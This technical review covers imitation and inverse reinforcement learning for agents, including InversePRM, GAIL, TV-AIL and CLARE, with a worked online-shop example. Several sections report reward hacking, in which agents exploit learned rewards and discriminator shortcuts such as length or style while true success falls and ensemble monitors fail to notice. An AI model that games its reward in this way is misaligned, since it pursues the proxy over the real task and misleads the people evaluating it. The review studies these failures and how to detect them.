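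On pages that only the agent visits, the loss raises the value of whatever the agent would do now. In the refund loop of situation (c), it lowers the value of the click that led to the details page and raises the value of the "Back" click the agent would now make there. The next transition in that rollout lowers the value of the "Back" click the agent actually made. If the network represents the two "Back" clicks similarly, these effects largely cancel. If it distinguishes them, for example because the accompanying reasoning differs, the click the agent would now make keeps an increase that no expert data support.

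Learning Q can help the agent recover. In situation (a), signing in again earns a low reward because it appears in no recording. But its Q-value also includes later rewards, which may be higher if the order pages that follow resemble the employee's. Signing in can then outrank giving up, provided that some rollout contains a successful sign-in and the classifier doesn't become too certain. An ideal classifier would push the reward for a step the expert never takes towards minus infinity, and no later gain could make up for that.

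Actions in the last row matter most once training begins, because step 4 needs scores for text the agent has just written. Those scores come almost entirely from generalisation, and only the penalty limits how far the agent can follow them.

### Near-expert results, from 10,000 demonstrations

Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, using at most 30 commands such as "go to shelf 1". The expert was a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the learner had 3 billion. Choudhury tested both on 134 games unlike those used for training.

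| Agent | Success | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from the demonstrations | 63.4% | 85 |
| InversePRM, first round | 82.8% | 111 |
| InversePRM, second round | 86.6% | 116 |
| Expert | 91.0% | 122 |

The lead over cloning was 26 games in the first round, far more than luck would explain. The second round added only five, which could well be chance. Choudhury attributes the lead to InversePRM practising in the game and correcting its mistakes, whereas a cloned agent struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path. The improvement was uneven across tasks. On those that involve two objects, the agent won 6 of 17 games before training, still 6 after the first round and 11 after the second, against the expert's 16.

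Demonstrations also made learning faster. AgentPRM, a companion method that learns from whether each rollout succeeded, reached 73.9% after its first round and 85.8% after its second, using 70,000 rollouts.

InversePRM had 10,000 demonstrations, about three for each of the game's 3,257 training tasks, so none of this tests learning from few demonstrations. At the expert's test average of 11.9 actions per game, that is roughly 119,000 expert steps, compared with 21 in the shop. The same kinds of rooms, objects and commands recur, so a new game probably resembles many recorded ones. The result shows that a reward of this kind can train a language-model agent when the demonstrations cover the task well, but not how few demonstrations would be enough.

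### The learned reward rises while success falls

Choudhury also used AgentPRM to show how such training can go wrong. Its reward model predicts, for each action, the average success of the rollouts that included it. With a reward model fitted to 10,000 rollouts, the agent improved for about 400 training steps. Over-optimisation then reduced its success rate from 82% to 70%, even though the learned reward on validation data kept rising.

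The reward in this experiment came from real outcomes. A reward learned from demonstrations is learned without data on which of the agent's attempts succeeded, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer. But Choudhury doesn't report the same comparison for InversePRM, so it is unknown how soon an agent would over-optimise that reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism. Early in training, high-scoring outputs tend to be good. Stronger optimisation then moves the agent towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

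Refitting the reward during training helps keep the model from exploiting it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its answers alone, using a discriminator as the reward. When they froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. They saw no such drift over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training alongside the student. InversePRM falls between these two setups because it holds Q fixed for 400 training steps and then refits it.

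Choudhury looked for a way to detect over-optimisation without measuring success. One common idea is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and check whether their scores diverge. The scores should be close on states similar to the training data and differ on unfamiliar ones. Choudhury trained each model on a different part of the data, but all of their scores kept rising as the agent trained, so the ensemble didn't reveal the fall in success.

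A plausible reason is that splitting the data doesn't add any missing states. Every part came from the same agent's rollouts, and similar networks are likely to extrapolate from them in similar ways. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that, for chat and coding models, disagreement is an ineffective signal when the reward models share the biases of their training data. In the shop example, no member of an ensemble trained on three returns would have an expired session in its training data.

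### Source shortcuts

A discriminator can distinguish expert from agent by features unrelated to the task. For example, the employee may give short reasons for a return ("wrong colour"), while the agent writes full sentences. A source shortcut is a feature like this, which indicates who produced a trajectory but not whether it is good.

A shortcut can outweigh the task. Suppose the employee writes a short reason in 95% of returns and the agent in 5%, while she picks the right item 99% of the time and the agent 80%. If style and item are independent, the ideal logit is the sum of a term for each, such as ln(0.95/0.05) for a short reason and ln(0.01/0.20) for a wrong item.

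| Return | Style term | Item term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item, short reason | 2.94 | 0.21 | 3.16 |
| Wrong item, short reason | 2.94 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| Right item, full sentences | −2.94 | 0.21 | −2.73 |
| Wrong item, full sentences | −2.94 | −3.00 | −5.94 |

A wrong return written in the employee's style scores higher than a correct return written in the agent's own style. The agent gains 5.9 in reward by adopting the employee's style and 3.2 by choosing the right item, and the style is much easier to learn.

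Retraining removes this shortcut because once the agent writes short reasons as often as she does, the style term is zero and only the item term remains. This works only for features the agent can copy without harm. If the human recordings contain no written reasoning, the agent would have to stop reasoning to match them.

Having few demonstrations makes the problem much worse, because coincidences look like patterns. If there are 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each present in half of all returns and independent of the others, three recordings will agree on about 250 of them by chance. A new rollout will practically never match all 250, so a discriminator that combines them can reject almost anything, including the employee's own fourth return. On average, ten recordings will agree on about two of the features, and 10,000 will agree on effectively none.

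The clearest evidence from text comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. They warn that a discriminator given raw text can use any statistical difference between human and model writing, including verbosity, word choice and formatting. In their story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on length. The model's stories swung between long and short during training, and their quality scores were lower. Training was steadier when the discriminator saw only a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. The discriminator can't use features that the description leaves out, but someone has to decide in advance what to include.

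Damani and colleagues also trained a model to fix bugs using only the discriminator's reward, with 22,000 training examples of human fixes. The model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes were not correct any more often. They point out that the size of an edit is directly visible in a demonstration, while its correctness is only implicit. Because the human fixes came without reasoning, they deleted the model's reasoning before giving its code to the discriminator, which removed one obvious shortcut for telling them apart.

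### A training run that looked stable

A robotics benchmark shows how hard such failures can be to notice. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) used a table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. They trained an agent with GAIL for about 5 million steps. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% expected from guessing. In theory, a GAIL discriminator reaches values like these when the learner has nearly matched the expert.

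The agent played poorly, mostly moving to the centre and staying passive. In matches against itself, it ended 20.1% of episodes with its own peg in a goal, compared with 15.7% for a cloned agent.

Sohm and colleagues then tested the discriminator on expert transitions in which they varied only the distance between peg and ball. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had sensibly learned that experts stay close to the ball. But the logit moved only between 0.00 and 0.09, which corresponds to outputs between 0.50 and 0.52. If other features change the score by more than this, the agent will have trouble learning from distance.

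Action size may well be such a feature. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of its steps. Sohm and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator may have told the agent from the expert by action size alone, so they don't blame the poor play on the weak distance signal.

Their explanation doesn't fit the accuracy figure very well. A rule that attributes every command above 0.2 metres per second to the agent would be right on about 99.8% of a balanced sample, but the discriminator was right on only 55–60%. It may have learned the shortcut only partly. Sohm and colleagues also froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's steps passed 75%, which may have limited its learning. Either way, the expert and the agent behaved very differently, although the training figures made them look nearly alike.

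### Why accuracy near 50% proves little

For balanced samples, the accuracy of the best possible discriminator is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\left|\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\right|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two occupancies are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It limits how accurate any discriminator can be, so a real discriminator's accuracy gives a lower limit on the distance. In KlaskTron-IL, 55–60% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.1 to 0.2. The simple speed rule's accuracy implies at least 0.996.

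Low accuracy can also mean that the discriminator's inputs omit the information that determines success. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a robot arm to put objects on a plate, using a discriminator that received eight joint positions and nothing about the object. An arm that makes the right movements with an empty gripper could produce the same inputs as one that succeeds. In the shop, a discriminator given only the sequence of buttons would not detect that the agent had returned the wrong kettle.

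High discriminator accuracy is not a clear sign of failure either. In Ma and colleagues' chat experiments, accuracy averaged about 90% in the run they examined, and their students still improved. In Zhu and Wang's early runs, one discriminator reached 99.8% and another stayed at 70–80%, but neither made the arm more successful than it was at the start.

When training fails, the reward may not be the cause. With one discriminator recipe and a small learning rate for the arm's policy, Zhu and Wang got 26.2% success, the same as before training. With a learning rate 25 times larger, they got 68.8%. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap, but a reward that seems useless in one run can evidently work in another.

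### Checks that can expose a failing reward

The most direct check is to plot the learned reward beside true success on held-out tasks at regular points in training. If the reward rises while success falls, the agent is exploiting the reward. This requires judging success only on the held-out tasks, so a person at the shop could look up 50 test returns by hand at each checkpoint, even if grading every rollout would take too long.

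Fifty tasks may be too few to reliably detect a drop like the one in AgentPRM, from 82% to 70%. That drop is about 2.3 standard errors if each figure comes from 134 separate tasks, but only 1.4 if each comes from 50. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes the comparison more sensitive.

Zhu and Wang's runs suggest two precautions. The first is to run a control with a random reward, because a single good checkpoint doesn't show that the learned reward works. When they replaced the learned reward with random noise in one run, success in training attempts still peaked at 42%. The second is to check whether success lasts until the end of the test. At one point, the arm put the object on the plate in 68.8% of tests, but the object was still there at the end in only 46.5%. In one test, the arm placed the object and then picked it up again. An agent that submits a return and then cancels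 it would show the same gap.

Changing one feature at a time, as Sohm and colleagues did, can reveal what the score depends on. For the shop, one would take a recorded step and change only the order number or the wording of the reason, which should barely move the score. Changing the selected item to the wrong one should lower it a lot. Text has far too many features to try by hand, and *UNMASK* (2026) offers a way to search for them in text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns that seem irrelevant to the task, each with a small test that a program can run on any text. A language model then edits examples to check whether the classifier relies on a pattern. A probe covers only the features that a person or model proposed, and an edited page may itself be unlike anything in the training data.

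A stronger test of the reward is to start rollouts from expert states. Someone restores a test copy of the site to a page from a recording, lets the agent continue from there ten times, and marks which rollouts succeed. The learned reward should score the successful ones higher. All ten share the same history up to that page, and the agent produced everything after it, so the reward can't rank them by telling the expert's steps from the agent's. Repeating this for each of 21 recorded steps takes 210 rollouts.

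The branches can also start with a deliberate departure from the recording, such as an expired session, the shortcut link on the account page or the refund comparison page. The test then covers situations (a) to (c) directly. It still misses problems that appear only after many unusual steps, and it needs a site that can be reset without issuing real refunds.

### No agent test with only a handful of demonstrations

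As of early December 2026, no paper published this year appears to have tested web or coding agents with a reward learned from fewer than about 100 demonstrations. Several come close but differ in some respect.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a tool-use experiment, but the tasks are synthetic arithmetic problems and involve no website navigation. There are five tools (add, subtract, multiply, divide and power). Each demonstrator can use only one and writes "unknown" wherever another is needed. *rePIRL* learns process rewards for maths and coding problems and leaves agent tasks to future work.

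Other researchers use a few demonstrations to guide agents without learning a reward from them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) puts demonstrations in the agent's prompt during training and gradually removes them. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives a computer-use agent the relevant part of a demonstration at each step, while a verifier that inspects the machine's final state supplies the reward. Neither method relies on a discriminator to score unfamiliar pages, so their results can't show whether a discriminator would score such pages well. Damani and colleagues, whose three training sets have between 15,000 and 25,000 examples, list limited demonstrations as future work.

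## Why do a few demonstrations sometimes suffice?

Adversarial imitation, which trains a learner against a discriminator as GAIL does, has worked on simulated robots with far fewer demonstrations than the language-model experiments used. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a one-legged hopping robot from a single expert trajectory and measured the imitation gap, the expert's total reward minus the learner's.

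| Length of the task | Gap for a clone | Gap for adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3 | 16 |
| 500 steps | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 steps | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 steps | 6,241 | −32 |

For scale, Ho and Ermon's expert earned a reward of about 3,571 on this task. The clone performed well in 100-step runs but lost most of the reward in 1,000-step runs, as one would expect if its errors compound. The adversarial learner stayed close to the expert at every run length.

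Xu and colleagues credit Ho and Ermon with first observing this, but Ho and Ermon used single trajectories only on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole. They used at least four trajectories for the walking and hopping robots. With four, GAIL scored 3,614 on the hopping task and behavioral cloning scored 51.

Cloning fails much worse in some papers than in others. *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022) reports that cloning does well on many of these robot tasks with one complete trajectory, and that results are clearly different when only some steps of the trajectory are kept. It also notes that the simulators are deterministic and start the robot in much the same position every time, so one full run may cover most of what the robot will meet. In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), clones matched the expert with 10 of Ho and Ermon's trajectories, whereas Ho and Ermon's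 own clone scored only 1,026 on the hopping task with 11. On a two-legged walking robot, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's loss, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task. The size of the gap in any one table therefore probably depends partly on how the clone was trained.

The source of the demonstrations matters too. Ho and Ermon's experts were trained policies rather than people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

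The advantage also appears without neural networks or robot simulators. Xu and colleagues reproduced it in a world with two actions and 20 states, of which 19 are good and one is a trap. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each state at each step. With one recording of 1,000 steps, the clone's gap was 998.9 out of 1,000, and the adversarial learner's was 0.7.

The clone's result is easy to check. At each step, the recording shows the right action in one good state, and the clone guesses in the other 18. If all 19 good states are equally likely, the clone errs on average 9 times in 19 and earns about one unit of reward before it falls into the trap. The adversarial learner, trained on the same recording, almost never fell in.

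### How later steps teach earlier ones

Xu and colleagues' method, TV-AIL, chooses the policy whose visits differ least from the recorded ones in total variation distance:

$$\min_\pi\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\left|d_h^{\pi}(s,a)-\hat d_h^{E}(s,a)\right|.$$

Here d is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s at step h, and d̂ is the share of recordings in which the expert did so. This is equivalent to a game against a discriminator, as in GAIL.

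Their smallest example has two steps and can be pictured as a very simple shop website. At each step, the site shows form A or form B with equal probability. The right choice is always "Continue", which earns 1 and leads to the next form. "Close account" earns nothing and locks the learner out for good. The learner knows where each button leads, but not which one is right. It has two recordings, one showing form A twice and the other showing A and then B, so neither shows form B at step 1.

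A clone copies "Continue" wherever a recording shows it and guesses on form B at step 1. It gets locked out in a quarter of its attempts and loses both units of reward each time, so its gap is 0.5.

For TV-AIL, let p be the probability that the learner clicks "Continue" on form B at step 1.

| p | Mismatch at step 1 | Mismatch at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
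| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mismatch at step 1 is always 1, because neither button on form B appears in the recordings. At step 2, forms A and B each appear in half of the recordings. A learner that always continues matches this exactly. A learner that sometimes closes the account is locked out in (1−p)/2 of its attempts, a state no expert ever reached, and sees the two forms correspondingly less often. The total mismatch is 2 − p, so the best policy always continues and its gap is zero.

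Even an ideal discriminator gives a click on either button the same low score, so the learner can tell the buttons apart only by the pages they lead to. It learns from the demonstrations which later pages to aim for, and uses its knowledge of the site to work out which button leads to them.

Xu and colleagues extend this argument to longer tasks by working backwards from the second-to-last step. In tasks of this kind, one recording is enough for TV-AIL to choose the right action in every good state at every step except the last. The learner may still err at the last step in states that no recording shows, because there is no later step to guide it.

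### A guarantee that ignores the length of the task

Only the last step can go wrong, and it is worth at most one unit of reward. With S states and N recordings, the expected gap is therefore at most of order

$$\min\left\{1,\sqrt{S/N}\right\}.$$

The length of the task, H, does not appear. The proof covers tasks in which the right action earns 1 and can lead from any good state to any other. Every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, from which the agent cannot return to a good one.

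Tasks at the opposite extreme have unconnected states, so the learner stays in its starting state whatever it does. Suppose half of the shop's requests are refunds and half are exchanges, and a request never changes type. By chance, 4 of 10 recordings are refunds and 6 are exchanges. If the learner handles every request correctly, its visits differ from the recordings by 0.1 for each type, or 0.2 in total. If it handles only 80% of refunds correctly, its correct refunds make up 40% of all requests, as in the recordings. The mistakes add 0.1 and the exchanges still differ by 0.1, so the total is again 0.2.

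TV-AIL has no reason to prefer the first policy, and the second loses 0.1 units of reward at every step, or 3 over 30 steps. A clone would get both types right, because the recordings show what to do with each. When TV-AIL picks at random among tied policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap on some tasks of this kind is at least of order

$$\min\left\{H,\;H\sqrt{S/N}\right\}.$$

They also prove that it is never worse than this order on any task with a finite table of states.

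The next table evaluates these formulas for a task with 100 states and 30 steps, where the largest possible loss is 30. It leaves out constant factors, so the entries give only a rough scale.

| Method and type of task | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV-AIL, every mistake leads to a trap | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| TV-AIL, worst case | 30 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Cloning, worst case | 30 | 30 | 9 |

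With 10 recordings, the worst-case bounds guarantee nothing. Even 10,000 recordings leave a possible loss of about 3 for TV-AIL.

Rajaraman and colleagues combine the two approaches in an algorithm that copies the expert in every recorded state and matches visits only in the other states, which prevents mistakes like the one with refunds. Its worst-case gap is at most of order S·H^1.5/N, or about 1.6 in the last column. With 10 recordings, its guarantee is no better than those of the other methods.

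### What the proof assumes

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. Xu and colleagues take the expert to be deterministic, but say that several actions can be right if the reward depends only on the state. They also extend the result to policies whose total mismatch is ε above the minimum. The bound then grows by 8ε/c, where c is the smallest probability, under the learner's policy, of getting from one good state to another particular good state by some later step. With 99 good states, c is at most 1/99, so the extra term is at least 792ε. The optimisation therefore has to be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful, although policies trained by gradient descent did well in the 20-state world.

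The assumption of a finite table matters more. In a table, the discriminator compares visits state by state, so a trap can't get a high score just by resembling a recorded page. With a neural network as the discriminator, it can. The analysis therefore explains why a few demonstrations are enough for an ideal discriminator, but it doesn't cover reward extrapolation. Xu and colleagues list learned functions as an open problem.

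Matching the expert's later steps can also lead the learner to the wrong action. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) constructs a task with two states in which the expert spends half of its later steps in each. A finite set of recordings will usually show one state slightly too often. With reasonable probability, the learner deviates from the expert at the first step because this brings its later visits closer to the recorded ones. With 100 recordings, it then spends 45% of its later steps in the rewarding state instead of 50%. A trap gives a clear signal only because the expert never visits it. Here the expert visits both states, so the learner fits sampling noise in how often each one was recorded.

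### What access to the environment buys

An offline learner can't use this kind of guidance, because it never observes where its actions lead. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a worst-case lower bound of order S·H²/N, capped at H, for every offline method. Cloning matches this bound, so no other offline method can do better in the worst case.

Their construction has one trap, one common state and many rare ones. The right action leads to a fresh random draw from the good states, and any other action leads to the trap. With 100 states and 1,000 recordings, each of the 98 rare states has a probability of 1 in 1,001 at each step. About 37% of them will be missing from the recordings at any given step, so the learner meets an unrecorded state on about 3.6% of its steps. If it guesses between two actions each time, it loses about 7 of the 30 units of reward. (The formula gives 30, which shows how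 much the constants can matter.)

Xu and colleagues point out that this construction also meets the conditions for TV-AIL's better guarantee. TV-AIL therefore loses at most about one unit of reward on a task that is as hard as possible for offline methods. Both use the same demonstrations, and the whole difference comes from knowing where actions lead.

Asking the expert during training wouldn't help on this task, because one mistake puts the learner in the trap, where it can learn nothing from the expert about the good states. Even a learner that knows the environment can't work out the right action if states are unconnected and it starts in one that no recording shows. Rajaraman and colleagues use such tasks to prove that every method, even with full knowledge of the dynamics, can lose on the order of min(H, S·H/N).

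This problem remains even in small environments. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and only two candidate policies. With N demonstrations of an H-step task, every method loses at least on the order of H/N units of reward, even when the dynamics are known, the expert can be queried and recovery from mistakes is possible. For three demonstrations of a 30-step task, that loss is on the order of 10 units.

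Xu and colleagues assume that the learner already knows how the environment behaves. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) study a learner that has to find this out by trial. Their learner estimates the reward from demonstrations and learns the dynamics from practice. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, whereas for cloning it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. With a million candidate rewards and a billion billion candidate policies, the saving is only a factor of three. The result requires the true reward, the true dynamics and the best policy to be among the candidates.

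Questioning the expert can also let a learner use a simpler model. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that if a learner can ask the expert about states it reaches, its model only has to represent the expert's Q-values, not the expert's full policy, which can be much more complicated. They also prove that offline learners can't get this benefit in general. In their tests, with 10 rounds of questions, their method's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. GAIL and AIRL never question the expert, so this result doesn't apply to them.

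### Which agent tasks have this structure?

Xu and colleagues tested simulated robots and small tabular problems. They did not test language-model agents, so comparing their conditions with web and coding tasks is an inference.

Later steps can guide earlier ones only if a mistake leads to states that the discriminator can distinguish from the expert's. Deleting a file that the rest of a coding task needs, with no backup, resembles falling into a trap. Later commands fail with errors that no expert recording contains, so the damage is visible at every later step. Sending a payment to the wrong person is just as final but may be harder to detect, because the site shows "Payment sent" either way. A discriminator that doesn't use the recipient's name will score the page as expert-like.

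The three situations in the shop fit less well, because none of them is a trap. After the expired session in (a), the learner can sign in and carry on, but it reaches every later page a few steps late. TV-AIL compares visits step by step, so it would count those pages as mismatches and might score recovering little better than giving up. GAIL pools all steps, so the order pages reached after signing in could still favour recovery, as they can with InversePRM, though no theorem guarantees it. With the shortcut in (b), the learner arrives early, so matching would tend to discourage a good route. The loop in (c) keeps the learner away from recorded pages while it lasts, so matching should discourage it, but the learner can leave at any time and a brief detour matters little.

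A more basic difficulty is that an agent's state is its whole history. In the example with two forms, the right click on an unrecorded form leads back to a recorded one, but histories that differ never merge. Once a history differs from every recording, all of its continuations do too, so under an exact comparison right and wrong actions are equally unfamiliar at every later step. The learner then gets no guidance unless the discriminator treats the recorded form as the same page however the learner reached it. A discriminator that is given only the current page does this, but it cannot detect when the agent repeats itself.

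The learner must also find out where the wrong actions lead. When it doesn't know the dynamics in advance, it learns that "Close account" is a trap by clicking it, probably many times. For payments, deletions and refunds, that is acceptable only on a test copy of the system.

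## How do conservative corrections lower rewards outside the data?

A learner that can't safely try an unfamiliar button needs a reward that discourages clicking it. Conservative (or pessimistic) methods provide this by using a low estimate of the reward wherever data are thin. For example, if the discriminator gives an unfamiliar refund page 0.95, the correction removes most of that score because no recording supports it.

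### The mean minus a multiple of the spread

The simplest version trains an ensemble of reward networks on the same demonstrations, each from different starting weights, and treats a wide spread in their scores as a sign of thin data. If μ is the average score of a route and σ is the standard deviation across the networks, the conservative reward is

$$r_{\text{low}}=\mu-k\sigma,$$

where a larger k means more caution. Here is what an ensemble might give for three ways of behaving in the shop.

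| Behaviour | Mean | Spread | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert route | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Useless loop | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Valid shortcut | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −1.90 |

Ideally, k would put the loop below the expert route and the shortcut above it. The loop falls below the expert route when 1.6 − 0.9k < 1.0 − 0.1k, which means k > 0.75. The shortcut stays above the expert route only when 1.3 − 0.8k > 1.0 − 0.1k, which means k < 0.43, so no k does both. Every k that keeps the shortcut above the expert route also ranks the loop highest of all.

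A route's ranking depends on its extra mean score per unit of extra spread, which is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the loop and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the shortcut. Changing k moves the cut-off but leaves the loop's ratio higher than the shortcut's. More data could reverse that order. If new data reduced the shortcut's spread to 0.3 without changing its mean, its ratio would be 1.5, and any k between 0.75 and 1.5 would give the right ranking.

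Another way to find thin data is to count how often people took each action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, do this implicitly, for tasks where each recorded step already has a known reward R. They fit a network to those rewards and at the same time push down its output on random actions. With constant factors absorbed into the caution level b, the result is

$$r(s,a)=R(s,a)-b\,\frac{u}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)},$$

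where u is the chance of picking the action at random and π̄ is how often it occurs in the data for that state. On a page with ten buttons, one that people clicked half the time loses 0.2b and one they clicked 1% of the time loses 10b. A button that nobody clicked would go to minus infinity, so the method limits all outputs to the range of rewards in the data. The loop and the shortcut both begin with a click the employee never made, so this correction would push both clicks towards the same minimum.

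### How CLARE builds caution into a learned reward

Yue and colleagues, who named the reward extrapolation error, designed CLARE to reduce it. CLARE works offline with two fixed datasets. One holds expert steps, and the other holds steps by less skilled agents, which show what happens away from the expert's path. CLARE first trains a dynamics model on both, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The learner then practises inside this model, and training alternates between improving the learner and updating the reward r to minimise

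$$L(r)=Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}[\beta r]+Z\,\psi(r).$$

| Term | Effect of minimising it |
|---|---|
| Z·E_model[r] | Lowers the reward on steps the learner takes inside the dynamics model |
| −E_expert[r] | Raises the reward on the expert's recorded steps |
| −E_all data[βr] | Raises or lowers the reward on each recorded step, depending on the sign of its weight β |
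| Z·ψ(r) | Stops rewards from growing without limit (in the experiments, ψ is the squared reward) |

The factor Z is 1 plus the average weight. It balances the lowering against the raising.

If every weight is zero, this is ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose also that the squared-reward term covers recorded and imagined steps equally. Setting the derivative to zero for a single step then gives

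$$r^*=\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}=2D^*-1,$$

which is the ideal discriminator's output, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A step that only the learner takes gets −1. A step that appears in neither the recordings nor the imagined rollouts still contributes nothing to the loss, so its reward depends on generalisation, as before. The dynamics model makes this region smaller, because the learner can wander onto many odd pages in imagination and have their rewards lowered without touching the real site.

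The dynamics model may itself be wrong, and the weights β are there to deal with that. Yue and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall is at most

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{model error}]+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{imagined},\text{recorded})+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{recorded},\text{expert}),\qquad C=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The shortfall is measured in average reward per step, and it cannot exceed 2 because true rewards lie between −1 and 1. Model error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. One of the other two distances compares the learner's visits inside the model with the recorded expert visits, and the other compares the recorded visits with the expert's true occupancy.

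The weights follow from a trade-off in this bound. Suppose the learner moves a small share δ of its visits from a step the model predicts badly to the step it predicts best. This lowers the bound by δ times the difference in C × model error between the two steps, but raises it by 2δ because the visits now match the expert's less closely. The move therefore lowers the bound overall when the difference is more than 2.

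| C × model error for a recorded step | Weight β | How often the learner should take the step |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest of any step | Positive (or zero if no expert steps are dropped) | At least as often as the expert |
| Above the lowest by up to 2 | Zero | As often as the expert |
| Above the lowest by more than 2 | Negative, cancelling the expert term | Never |

With a discount of 0.99, C is 198, so an expert step is dropped completely once its model error exceeds the lowest error by just over one percentage point.

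The model's true error is unknown, so the practical version estimates it. Yue and colleagues train seven dynamics networks and keep the best five. Each network predicts the next state and a variance, and the largest of the five variances is the error estimate. The user sets a threshold u. Recorded steps with an estimate below u get a positive weight. Above u, expert steps get a weight that cancels them, and steps from the other dataset get zero.

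Suppose there are 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 from another dataset, and the model is uncertain about 1,000 of each. CLARE gives each uncertain expert step a weight of −2 and each of the 8,000 predictable steps a weight of 0.25. In effect, it takes the uncertain fifth of the expert's visits and spreads it over all the predictable steps. The learner should then take each predictable expert step nine times as often as each predictable step from the other dataset.

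This could backfire with three demonstrations. The click that confirms a return would appear only three times, so the model might well predict its outcome badly. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, CLARE stops steering the learner towards that click, even though the return requires it. The bound doesn't help either, because when histories never repeat, the distance between three recordings and the expert's true occupancy is close to 1, and that term alone brings the bound to its maximum of 2.

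### CLARE's scores, and where they come from

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with 10,000 recorded steps per run, and the table shows some of the results. Walker2d is a two-legged walker, Hopper has one leg, and Half-Cheetah is a two-legged runner. IQ-Learn is an offline method that learns one Q-function and derives both the reward and the policy from it.

| Robot and data | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Cloning | Expert |
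|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, half expert and half random | 2,873.8 | 256.9 | 17.8 | 5,010.4 |
| Walker2d, expert only | 4,990.5 | 2,445.4 | 1,665.7 | 5,010.4 |
| Hopper, half expert and half random | 1,891.5 | 523.6 | 110.2 | 3,603.2 |
| Hopper, expert only | 2,604.5 | 2,854.4 | 1,436.1 | 3,603.2 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert only | 4,975.1 | 3,750.5 | 242.4 | 10,748.7 |

CLARE scored highest of six methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and data. The exception was Hopper with expert data only, where IQ-Learn scored about 10% higher.

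The huge lead in the first row is probably due more to the baselines than to caution. Cloning evidently copied the random actions as well as the expert ones, since its score would otherwise have been about the same when the other half of the Walker2d data came from a half-trained agent. Instead, it scored 1,674.2 with that data. CLARE gained almost nothing from the random data. It scored 2,858.3 on Walker2d from the 5,000 expert steps alone, and on Half-Cheetah the random data lowered its score from 1,714.3 to 1,113.8. Steps from the half-trained agent raised the Half-Cheetah score to 4,888.6, so the extra data helped when they came from fairly competent behaviour.

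A separate test varied the number of expert steps while keeping 50,000 steps from the half-trained agent. With only 2,000 expert steps, the learner mostly did about as well as the half-trained agent. It scored 3,439.9 on Walker2d, compared with 3,496.3 for the half-trained agent's data, and 4,753.9 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 4,667.8. It did clearly better than the half-trained agent on Hopper and somewhat worse on the fourth robot, a four-legged "ant". With 100,000 expert steps, the learner came close to the expert or passed it on all four robots.

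Even 2,000 steps is a lenient test of learning from few demonstrations. Yue and colleagues drew the steps at random from a large dataset, so they probably came from many different runs. Two complete runs of 1,000 steps would show much less variety.

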